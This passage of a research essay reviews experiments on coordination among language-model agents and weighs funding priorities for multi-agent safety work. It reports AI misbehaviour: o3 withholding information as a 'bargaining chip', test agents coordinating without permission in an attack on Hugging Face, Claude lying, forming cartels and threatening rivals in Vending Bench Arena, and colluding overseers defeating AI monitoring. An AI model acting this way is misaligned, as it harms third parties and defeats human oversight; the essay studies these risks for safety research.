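| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The two Gemini models failed for different reasons than o3 did. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting. o3 could finish tasks, since it completed 95% of the possible ones when the system did the sharing, but it did very badly when it had to share for itself.

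Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.16 between the models' scores in the ordinary game and their Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general capability based on people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result rules out a very close relation between capability and cooperation but not a strong one. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini is more informative because it shows that a stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company.

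### The puzzle of o3-mini

When requests were automated, o3-mini fell from 50% of the optimum to 17%, even though automating requests should never hurt an agent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3-mini fails mainly by not sharing. But in the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests truthfully, and it openly discussed withholding or bargaining in only 0.1% of its private notes.

The paper's other measurements suggest that automating the requests had unintended effects. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell to 77%, and it submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed, down from 95%. Withholding doesn't explain the drop in submissions. The agents may have had trouble keeping track of their own tasks when they no longer wrote the requests, or the requests may have distracted them.

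Overload is a less convincing explanation. The o3-mini teams exchanged about 820 messages in this version, up from 450, while teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly every possible task with about 630. The system repeated its requests every round until an agent had its pieces, so the extra messages may be as much a result of slow answers as a cause of them. A low score with automated requests doesn't by itself prove that a model is unwilling to help.

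### Whether the agents shared a goal

The evidence for deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3. About 39% of its private notes contained phrases such as "bargaining chip" or plans to hold information back, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These notes match what o3 did, although a model's notes may not reveal the real cause of its actions.

If o3 cared only about its own revenue, its failure wouldn't strictly count as miscoordination, because the agents wouldn't rank outcomes the same way. The instructions gave the agents a common goal, but the game recorded each agent's revenue separately and showed everyone the totals on a board. An agent that treated its own total as its real score would be indifferent to helping. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, the result would then be conflict, since some agents could have done better without making any other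 worse off.

Yadav and colleagues tried two remedies that help separate these explanations. One paid an agent a bonus for each piece it shared, worth a tenth of a task's value. An agent trying only to maximise the group's revenue already had enough reason to share, so a large response to the bonus suggests that individual payoffs matter to it. The other remedy left the payoffs unchanged and explicitly told agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks at once.

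The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while the explicit rule raised it to 63. For the other seven models, the rule worked better than the bonus, though sometimes only slightly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, rose from 94 tasks to 166 with the rule and 137 with the bonus. Most of the models therefore seem to have been limited more by failing to identify what the common goal required than by lacking an incentive to pursue it, with o3 as the main exception.

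Even o3 may have held pieces back partly because it misunderstood the rules. One of its notes proposed waiting before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although the rules let an agent keep whatever it sends. An agent that thinks it will lose a piece by sharing it may hold it back to complete its own task, even if it is not indifferent to the group. The explicit rule improved results without changing any payoffs, which also suggests some confusion about how to pursue the goal.

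The same doubt applies to the coding experiment. Khatua and colleagues count a task as a success only if both features work. However, they define each agent's goal as getting its own feature into the merged code, and neither agent sees the other's instructions. An agent could pursue that goal faithfully and pay too little attention to whether its partner's feature survived. But if the merge fails, both agents lose, so even agents that cared only about their own features had good reason to prevent conflicting edits.

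A developer can test whether a team failed because of a lack of skill, miscoordination or differing goals by changing one thing at a time. If a single agent with all the information also fails, the model lacks skill. If that agent succeeds and an agreed procedure fixes the team's problem, the agents were probably miscoordinating. If only a change in rewards fixes the problem, they probably didn't share the goal. All three causes can be present in a single experiment.

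### Skill at the task and skill at teamwork

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, measured individual skill and coordination within one game. In their benchmark, ALEM, a team of three agents explores a survival world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The team earns base points for tasks that one agent can do alone and coordination points for tasks that require several. Some joint tasks require agents to act on the same target in the same step, while others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time.

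The researchers tested 13 models, always in teams of three copies. The table gives some results at the hardest level, as percentages of the maximum:

| Team | Base score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.3 | 0.3 |
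| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 ranked second on base tasks but scored less than half as much as the smaller Gemma models on joint tasks. Its agents were helpful, trading with one another more than any other model's did, but they rarely completed the joint tasks. Tessera and colleagues conclude that individual competence is not enough for coordination.

The full results support the optimistic view more than this example does. Across the 13 models, base and coordination scores at the hardest level correlate at about 0.7. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Individual skill therefore seems to help with coordination, but it leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. Part of the correlation may also come from abilities that both kinds of task need, such as navigation.

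Messages were much more useful here than in the coding experiment. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the agents from communicating, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and the larger Gemma model's fell from 8.8 to 3.8, while their base scores changed little. Gemini's messages more often assigned actions to teammates and dealt with timing, which the joint tasks require. Gemini's coordination score also fell, to 9.7, when reasoning was at its lowest setting, although its base score dropped as well.

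Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed-model teams and compared each with its expected scores, the averages its three models got in single-model teams. All six had lower coordination scores than expected, by 3.3 points on average, while five had higher base scores. In one team of Gemini and two Gemma models, reassigning the agents' roles raised the coordination score from 5.0 to 8.6, still below the expected 11.9. The strongest member therefore didn't bring the others up to its own level.

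These results come from one game, and the proprietary models played only ten times at each level. The game rewards individual agents by default, although the researchers scored each team on its joint achievements. The human score comes from a single session by people who had helped make the benchmark. They reached it in 455 of the 10,000 available steps, which suggests that the models had ample room to improve.

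### When one agent is enough

Stronger models could also reduce miscoordination by making teams unnecessary. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Depending on the kind of team, the agents worked separately, talked as equals, were directed by a leader, or had a leader and also talked to one another. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the instructions, tools and maximum number of steps equal.

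Stronger models did better alone and in teams, but how teams compared with single agents depended heavily on the task. On financial research, where agents can look into different sources at the same time, teams with a leader scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft, although only the crafting agent was needed.

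Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents tends to lower the score on a task once a single agent scores above about 45%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of further tests on software and computer-terminal tasks. Because the threshold applies to the single agent's score on a particular task, a very capable model may still gain from a team if the task is hard enough.

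More capable models could reduce miscoordination by making teams unnecessary. Suppose today's model succeeds at a task 30% of the time alone and 40% in a team, while its successor succeeds 60% of the time alone and 55% in a team. People would use a team of today's agents despite the losses from miscoordination, but they would use only one agent with the new model. Miscoordination on that task would then disappear, even if the new agents were no better at working together than the old ones.

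Using a single agent instead of a team works only where one agent can do the whole team's job. Two cars on a road can't become one car, and two companies may not let a single agent see both companies' private data. People may also give the new model harder tasks, on which a single agent scores low enough that a team is worthwhile again.

The evidence for a general threshold is also weaker than the 94% figure suggests. Results from the same set of tasks tend to be similar, so 260 combinations of model, team and task provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the relation between a single agent's score and the benefit of a team is no longer statistically reliable after Kim and colleagues' own correction for this similarity. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the threshold as a practical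 rule for choosing a system, not a universal law.

Gains from teamwork can also appear to shrink as models improve because of how researchers measure them. *PACE* (2026) argues that a test for a threshold should use a measure such as the ratio of the odds of success. Suppose a team always doubles these odds. A model that succeeds 40% of the time alone will then succeed 57% of the time in a team, while one that succeeds 90% of the time alone will reach 95%. The gain falls from 17 points to 5, even though the odds double in both cases. The choice of measure can explain why gains shrink, but not why teams of strong agents sometimes do worse than one agent.

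Chance has a similar effect, because the single agent's score is both the baseline and part of the calculation of the team's gain. If an agent does badly in its solo test by chance, its baseline looks low and the team's gain looks large, and the reverse is true if it does well. On the software and terminal tasks, each combination had only 20 test items, so a model with a true success rate of 50% would often score 40% or 60% by luck.

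Very weak models may not gain from teams either. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to benefit from extra agents. Models with about 70 billion parameters did best in a team of moderate size, and their scores on reasoning tasks fell sharply when the team grew further. Teams may therefore be most useful to models that are competent enough to work together but not yet able to do the job alone.

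### What improved, and in which models

The experiments used different tasks and different models, so one can't put their results on a single scale. Sorted by what stronger models did better, they give a mixed picture:

| Experiment | Models | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profiles | Claude models up to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 groups reached about 85% | Groups of other models stayed at 36% or below |
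| Building a game | Five Claude models from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | Newer models merged most of their work | The games stayed bad, and only Sonnet 5 also shared files |
| Shared mazes | 32 models from 2025 or earlier | Larger and reasoning models usually did better | Nearly all did worse in pairs than alone |
| Paired coding | Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Messages reduced conflicting edits for most models | Messages didn't raise success, and the best models lost about half of theirs |
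| Free helping | Eight models from 2025 or earlier | No clear trend | o3 did far worse than o3-mini |
| ALEM | 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Gemini led on both base and joint tasks | GPT-5.4 was strong on base tasks and weak on joint ones |
| Single agents and teams | Nine models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scores rose for single agents and teams | Teams often gave no advantage where one agent already did well |

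Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence, but its own results with shared goals only partly fit that conclusion. Anthropic writes that more intelligent models perform better on hidden profiles, and its newer models also merged far more of their work. The conclusion also draws on its other experiments. In some of these the agents had opposing goals, which makes them poor evidence about agents that share a goal.

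Anthropic's claim is easier to defend if it is about what caused the improvement. The gains from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 could come from greater general ability or from more training on work with other agents. Sonnet 5 showed the best teamwork in the game experiment, and it is the newest of the three but not necessarily the most capable, because Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line.

The most discouraging results, from free helping and paired coding, come mainly from 2025 models, and the largest improvements come from 2026 models. This could mean the problem is fading, but the improved models worked on different tasks, and GPT-5.4 shows that a strong 2026 model could still be poor at joint work. Running the newest models on the older tests, with the same solo tests for comparison, would show much more clearly whether coordination is improving.

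## What each view implies for safety research

Researchers and funders have to choose projects before anyone knows whether miscoordination will fade. Work on a failure may be wasted if better models will fix it anyway, but a failure that will last may be easiest to fix early, before companies build products around incompatible rules.

### Comparing two projects

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that published the survey by Hammond and colleagues, chooses research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. It asks whether the work would help make advanced AI better at cooperating for everyone's benefit, whether someone would do it anyway, and whether the area lends itself to progress. A coordination failure can also disappear without any research aimed at it, if models become able to avoid it. One can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

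value of a project = share of harm it prevents × (early harm + *q* × later harm)

Early harm is the harm the failure causes over the next few years, while models are still too weak to avoid it. Later harm is the harm it causes after that if it persists, and *q* is the chance that it persists without the project.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. One would develop shared conventions for agents from different companies, and the other would study collusion. All the numbers in this example are invented:

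| | Shared conventions | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Early harm | 10 | 0 |
| Later harm if the problem persists | 100 | 250 |
| Chance that it persists | *q* | 80% |
| Share of harm the project prevents | 20% | 5% |
| Value of the project | 2 + 20*q* | 10 |

If *q* is 10%, the conventions project is worth 4 and the funder should choose the collusion project. If *q* is 80%, the conventions project is worth 18 and is clearly better. The two projects are worth the same when *q* is 40%. People who agree about every other number can therefore rank the projects in opposite orders if they disagree about whether miscoordination will fade.

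A funder who thinks 10% and 80% equally likely should use the average, 45%. The conventions project is then worth 11, slightly more than the collusion project. If an experiment could first reveal which figure is right, the funder would choose collusion (10) in one case and conventions (18) in the other, for an average of 14. The experiment would therefore add 3 to the expected value, nearly a third of the collusion project's value, so it would be worth doing first if it were cheap and quick.

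The value of *q* differs across kinds of miscoordination. In Cat and Dog, *q* may be low for the loss from mistakes but high for the loss from having no agreed code.

A failure that is certain to persist may be a poor target for research. For example, no project could find a fast method that gives the best joint plan for every task, or remove all risk from a coordinated attack when an enemy can block messages. A missing convention is a better target because people can fix it by publishing a standard.

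### If better models will fix the problem

Companies have commercial reasons to make their agents work together, since customers won't pay for agents that overwrite each other's files. Hammond and colleagues expect developers to have an incentive to create communication protocols, because these make agents more useful and bring in revenue. If ordinary product development will solve the problem, charities and governments can spend their money on other work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) applies this reasoning to research in general. The foundation is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually get funding elsewhere.

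Conflict and collusion are the obvious alternatives, since greater ability could make both worse. Collusion also threatens some methods that researchers hope will keep advanced AI safe. Many of these methods use one AI system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that they depend on the two systems having different objectives. An overseer that colludes might report what a person would expect to see, given what that person can observe, instead of what the other system did. Hammond and colleagues know of very few studies of how well such methods resist collusion.

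On this view, temporary safeguards against miscoordination may be enough until the models improve. Hammond and colleagues suggest that being able to undo agents' actions could prevent miscoordination. They also describe financial markets' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, includes circuit breakers and limits on how often agents may act among its tools for stabilising volatile networks. Such safeguards don't require agents to coordinate better, and developers can relax them later.

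However, near-term harm counts even if the failure is temporary. If the early harm in the example were more than 50 instead of 10, the conventions project would be worth more than the collusion project even if the failure were certain to fade.

The work also has to finish in time to reduce the early harm. Suppose that harm is 60, spread evenly over five years, but the project takes four years to produce anything usable. It can reduce only the last year's harm of 12, so its value is 2.4 + 20*q*. The funder should again prefer work on collusion unless *q* is above 38%. Near-term harm is therefore a better argument for quick safeguards than for long research programmes.

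Commercial development may also leave miscoordination between different companies' agents unsolved. Suppose two carmakers each lose 5 a year because their self-driving cars get in each other's way, and either could prevent this by redesigning its own cars at a cost of 6 a year. The redesign would save the two companies 10 in total, but the one that paid for it would save only 5, so neither has a reason to act alone. Although the cars share the goal of passing safely, each company wants the other to pay. Hammond and colleagues observe that many multi-agent risks have this structure, and they expect private companies to do too little about them without common protocols for regulating themselves.

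### When better coordination does harm

Agents can use the ability to coordinate for ends that people don't want. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that understanding other agents helps with deception and manipulation as well as cooperation. An agent that can commit to keeping an agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat. The foundation therefore wants to support what it calls differential progress, which means advancing skills that raise welfare in a wide range of settings faster than skills that are equally useful for harm.

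In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without permission in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes its training had made agents more willing to defer to one another. The company had trained them to work under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts. A willingness to follow the group's plan helps a team whose members would otherwise clash, but it also makes large-scale collusion more likely if the group adopts a bad plan. Anderson adds that training agents to communicate within tight limits could make their messages harder for people to read and monitor.

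Training agents to compete has its own dangers. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten competitors and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run rival businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to separate business training, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed both kinds of training from a later model. Developers therefore have to consider miscoordination, conflict and collusion together, because a method that reduces one can increase another.

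This risk changes the comparison between the two projects. Suppose the work on conventions would also make collusion easier, causing harm of 4. The value of that work falls to 20*q* − 2, and it is the better choice only if *q* is above 60%, up from 40% without this harm.

How much harm work on miscoordination could do depends on the remedy. Making agents better at predicting each other could help a cartel a great deal, while a rule that cars keep left would be of little use to it. This favours narrow conventions over training that improves coordination in general. But some narrow tools can also be misused. For example, an identifier that lets honest teammates recognise each other can also help members of a cartel find one another.

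Inspecting Intelligence's newsletter essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* disputes the claim that a very advanced AI would have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people intend, before it could coordinate many agents. The essay argues that such an AI could get nearly all the benefits of coordination by working with copies of itself or with agents of similar ability. It could supervise its copies with ordinary methods because it would be at least as intelligent as they are. Such a team would not normally face the harder problems of alignment, which are shaping what a new mind wants and overseeing a mind more capable than one's own. The essay allows that some coordination tools may be useful in alignment research. If it is right, though, work on miscoordination has to be justified mainly by the miscoordination it prevents, rather than by the help with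 alignment that some people hope for.

### If some failures will last

Some coordination failures may persist as agents become more capable, because agents can't create a prior agreement at the moment they need one. If so, the most useful research prepares agents before they meet. This includes developing shared conventions and protocols, identifiers, and fallback rules, and testing agents with those of other companies.

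A convention helps little until most agents follow it. Suppose a fraction *a* of the cars on unmarked roads follow a standard of keeping left, and the others choose a side at random. Two cars that follow the standard always pass safely, and any other pair does so half the time, so the share of safe passes is (1 + *a*²)/2.

| Cars that follow the standard | Encounters that end safely |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
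| Half | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| All | 100% |

When half of the cars adopt the standard, they achieve only a quarter of the possible improvement. Early adopters therefore gain little, so a large buyer or a regulator may have to start the process. Rival standards can be worse than slow adoption. If half of the cars follow a standard of passing on the left and the other half follow one of passing on the right, they pass safely only half the time, no better than if they all tossed coins.

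Identifiers could make rival standards compatible. Each car could announce which standard it follows, and every standard could include a rule that the one published first takes priority. This works only if the cars have time to exchange the information and can follow either standard. Identifiers also help an agent judge whether a promise comes from a teammate. But designing identifiers for AI agents is harder than giving each machine a serial number, because people can copy, modify or merge agents. Schmidt Sciences invites research on how to update and revoke an agent's identity in these cases.

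A standard can't anticipate every situation, but it can include a fallback rule for agents that notice they have no shared convention. For example, two drivers with no rule about which side to drive on could both slow to a crawl. Hayler and colleagues' advice to avoid arbitrary signals is a fallback rule of this kind, though it made agents too cautious in repeated games.

Testing models from different developers together can reveal which conventions are missing. If five companies have three models each, there are 90 pairs of models from different companies, and each pair may need testing on many tasks. If the companies instead agreed on a standard and built one reference agent that followed it, they could begin with 15 pairings, one for each model. These tests would show which models don't follow the standard, though models that work well with the reference agent might still fail with each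 other.

Companies do little multi-agent testing now. Anderson finds almost no such tests in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with new models. He names only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Hammond and colleagues think that developers may need to coordinate their safety testing, but that worries about commercial secrets could prevent it. They suggest governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

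### Whether to wait for the agents

A funder could postpone work on conventions until it is clear whether the problem persists. In the original example, the money would then go to the collusion project (worth 10) if the problem faded, and to the conventions project if it didn't. The conventions project would be too late to prevent the early harm, but it could still prevent 20% of the later harm, which is worth 20. The average value of waiting is 10 + 10*q*, which exceeds the 2 + 20*q* from starting on conventions at once when *q* is below 80%.

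This calculation assumes that late work is as effective as early work, which may be false for standards. Once many companies have built products around a protocol, each has a reason to keep it because the others do. If delay halves the share of harm that the conventions project can prevent, the late project is worth only 10. Waiting is then worth 10 whatever happens, and starting immediately is better if *q* is above 40%, the same threshold as before the funder considered waiting.

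According to Schmidt Sciences, protocols such as A2A, which lets agents communicate, are spreading quickly and tend to favor usefulness over security. It expects new systems to struggle to replace established ones, so its call focuses on testing and strengthening existing protocols. Hammond and colleagues suggest minimum standards for interoperability, so that customers aren't locked into one supplier because only its agents work together.

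The best argument for waiting is that agents might negotiate standards themselves. Even if they can't agree on a convention at the moment of action, they could meet beforehand, compare the situations they expect and publish a rule for each, far faster than human committees could. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Köster and colleagues in which learning agents established conventions and later switched to different ones, even giving up some of their own objectives when coordination required it. Inspecting Intelligence suggests that AIs may also build tools that people can't use, such as cryptographic proofs of what program an agent is running, stakes that an agent forfeits if it breaks an agreement, and complete records of its actions and written reasoning.

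If this happens, people may need to provide little more than a secure place for the agents to meet, a way to publish the result and permission for the agents to commit their companies to it. The negotiation would still have to take place in advance, because two cars can't hold it when they meet on a narrow road.

However, agents that negotiate for competing companies may not have a common interest. Every carmaker prefers some standard to none, but each may want the one that suits its existing cars. The agents would then be bargaining with mixed motives, and greater skill wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. They might also agree on a protocol that people can't understand. Hammond and colleagues argue that deliberately designed norms should be legible and enforceable, but a standard written by agents for agents could easily be illegible to people. So even if agents do most of the drafting, people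 have reason to decide in advance who must approve a standard and what it must let them inspect.

### Settings where agents cannot talk

Hammond and colleagues take a middle position. They expect miscoordination to decline in general, but think research on it matters most in settings where complexity, latency (delay in communication) or privacy keeps agents from using their superior ability to share information. In the formula, *q* is likely to stay high in these settings even if it is low elsewhere.

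Two cars meeting on a blind bend have no time to talk, so they need a rule beforehand. Agents managing an electricity network may have far more relevant data than they could send one another, so they need a way to decide what matters. Agents arranging a patient's transfer between two hospitals may have plenty of time, but privacy rules could keep them from sharing other patients' records.

Research can sometimes relax these constraints. For privacy, Schmidt Sciences mentions zero-knowledge techniques, which let an agent prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A hospital's agent could in principle prove that the hospital has a suitable free bed without revealing who is in the other beds. This would reduce the loss caused by agents holding separate information.

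Safety researchers who adopt the middle position could overlook failures among agents that can talk. The pairs of coding agents that Khatua and colleagues tested did badly even though they could exchange messages freely. Hammond and colleagues could reply that these failures are the most likely to fade, but the best evidence for this so far is one model's improvement at pooling private facts.

### What funders support

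The Cooperative AI Foundation is significantly less likely to rate work on fully cooperative settings highly for impact because, according to its 2025 call for proposals, the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. The foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* repeats this statement and also makes the risk of harmful consequences a criterion. The foundation plans to update its research priorities in 2027.

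This is a judgement about how much the failures matter, and one can accept it without believing that miscoordination will fade. In the formula, accepting it lowers the harm estimate and leaves *q* unchanged. One could dispute it by pointing to tasks in areas such as transport or emergency services, where clashes between agents with the same goal would be very harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers work that could benefit people on a very large scale, and gives coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of a narrower application.

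Research on miscoordination can still receive funding when it is a lower priority. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of about $151,000 to Eugene Vinitsky for a project called "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", whose title suggests work on unfamiliar partners.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports it. The fund is for research on large populations of agents deployed by many organisations. Its four areas are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight and control. Applications closed in August, and the partners expect to announce awards in autumn 2026.

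Schmidt Sciences writes that market forces will solve some of these problems and that the fund is for those that "fall through the gaps". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* makes this a selection criterion called philanthropic fit. Reviewers ask whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A project on how one company's agents divide up their work would probably struggle to meet this criterion, but one on identifiers that work across companies might meet it easily.

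The research agenda and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* show how the call treats several possible remedies for miscoordination:

| Work | Treatment in the joint call |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for agents that people can copy or modify | Included |
| Testing and strengthening existing protocols | Included |
| Choosing what information to give agents so that they miscoordinate less | Included |
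| Solutions that rely on one company controlling all the agents | Excluded |
| Training individual agents to cooperate, with tests only on single agents or pairs | Excluded |
| Improving agents' general ability to cooperate without a clear safety purpose | Excluded |
| Simple games without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents | Excluded |

The agenda mentions miscoordination by name only once, but much of its infrastructure work would help agents whether or not they share a goal. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, on multi-agent security, is similarly mixed, covering collusion and deception as well as better ways for agents to communicate, negotiate and coordinate reliably.

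Excluding simple games affects the forecast because researchers can calculate the best possible scores in these games, which they can't do in most realistic tests. Those scores let them distinguish mistakes that may fade as agents become more capable from losses that will remain. To use such games to estimate *q*, researchers would have to show how their results extend to realistic agents or find funding elsewhere.
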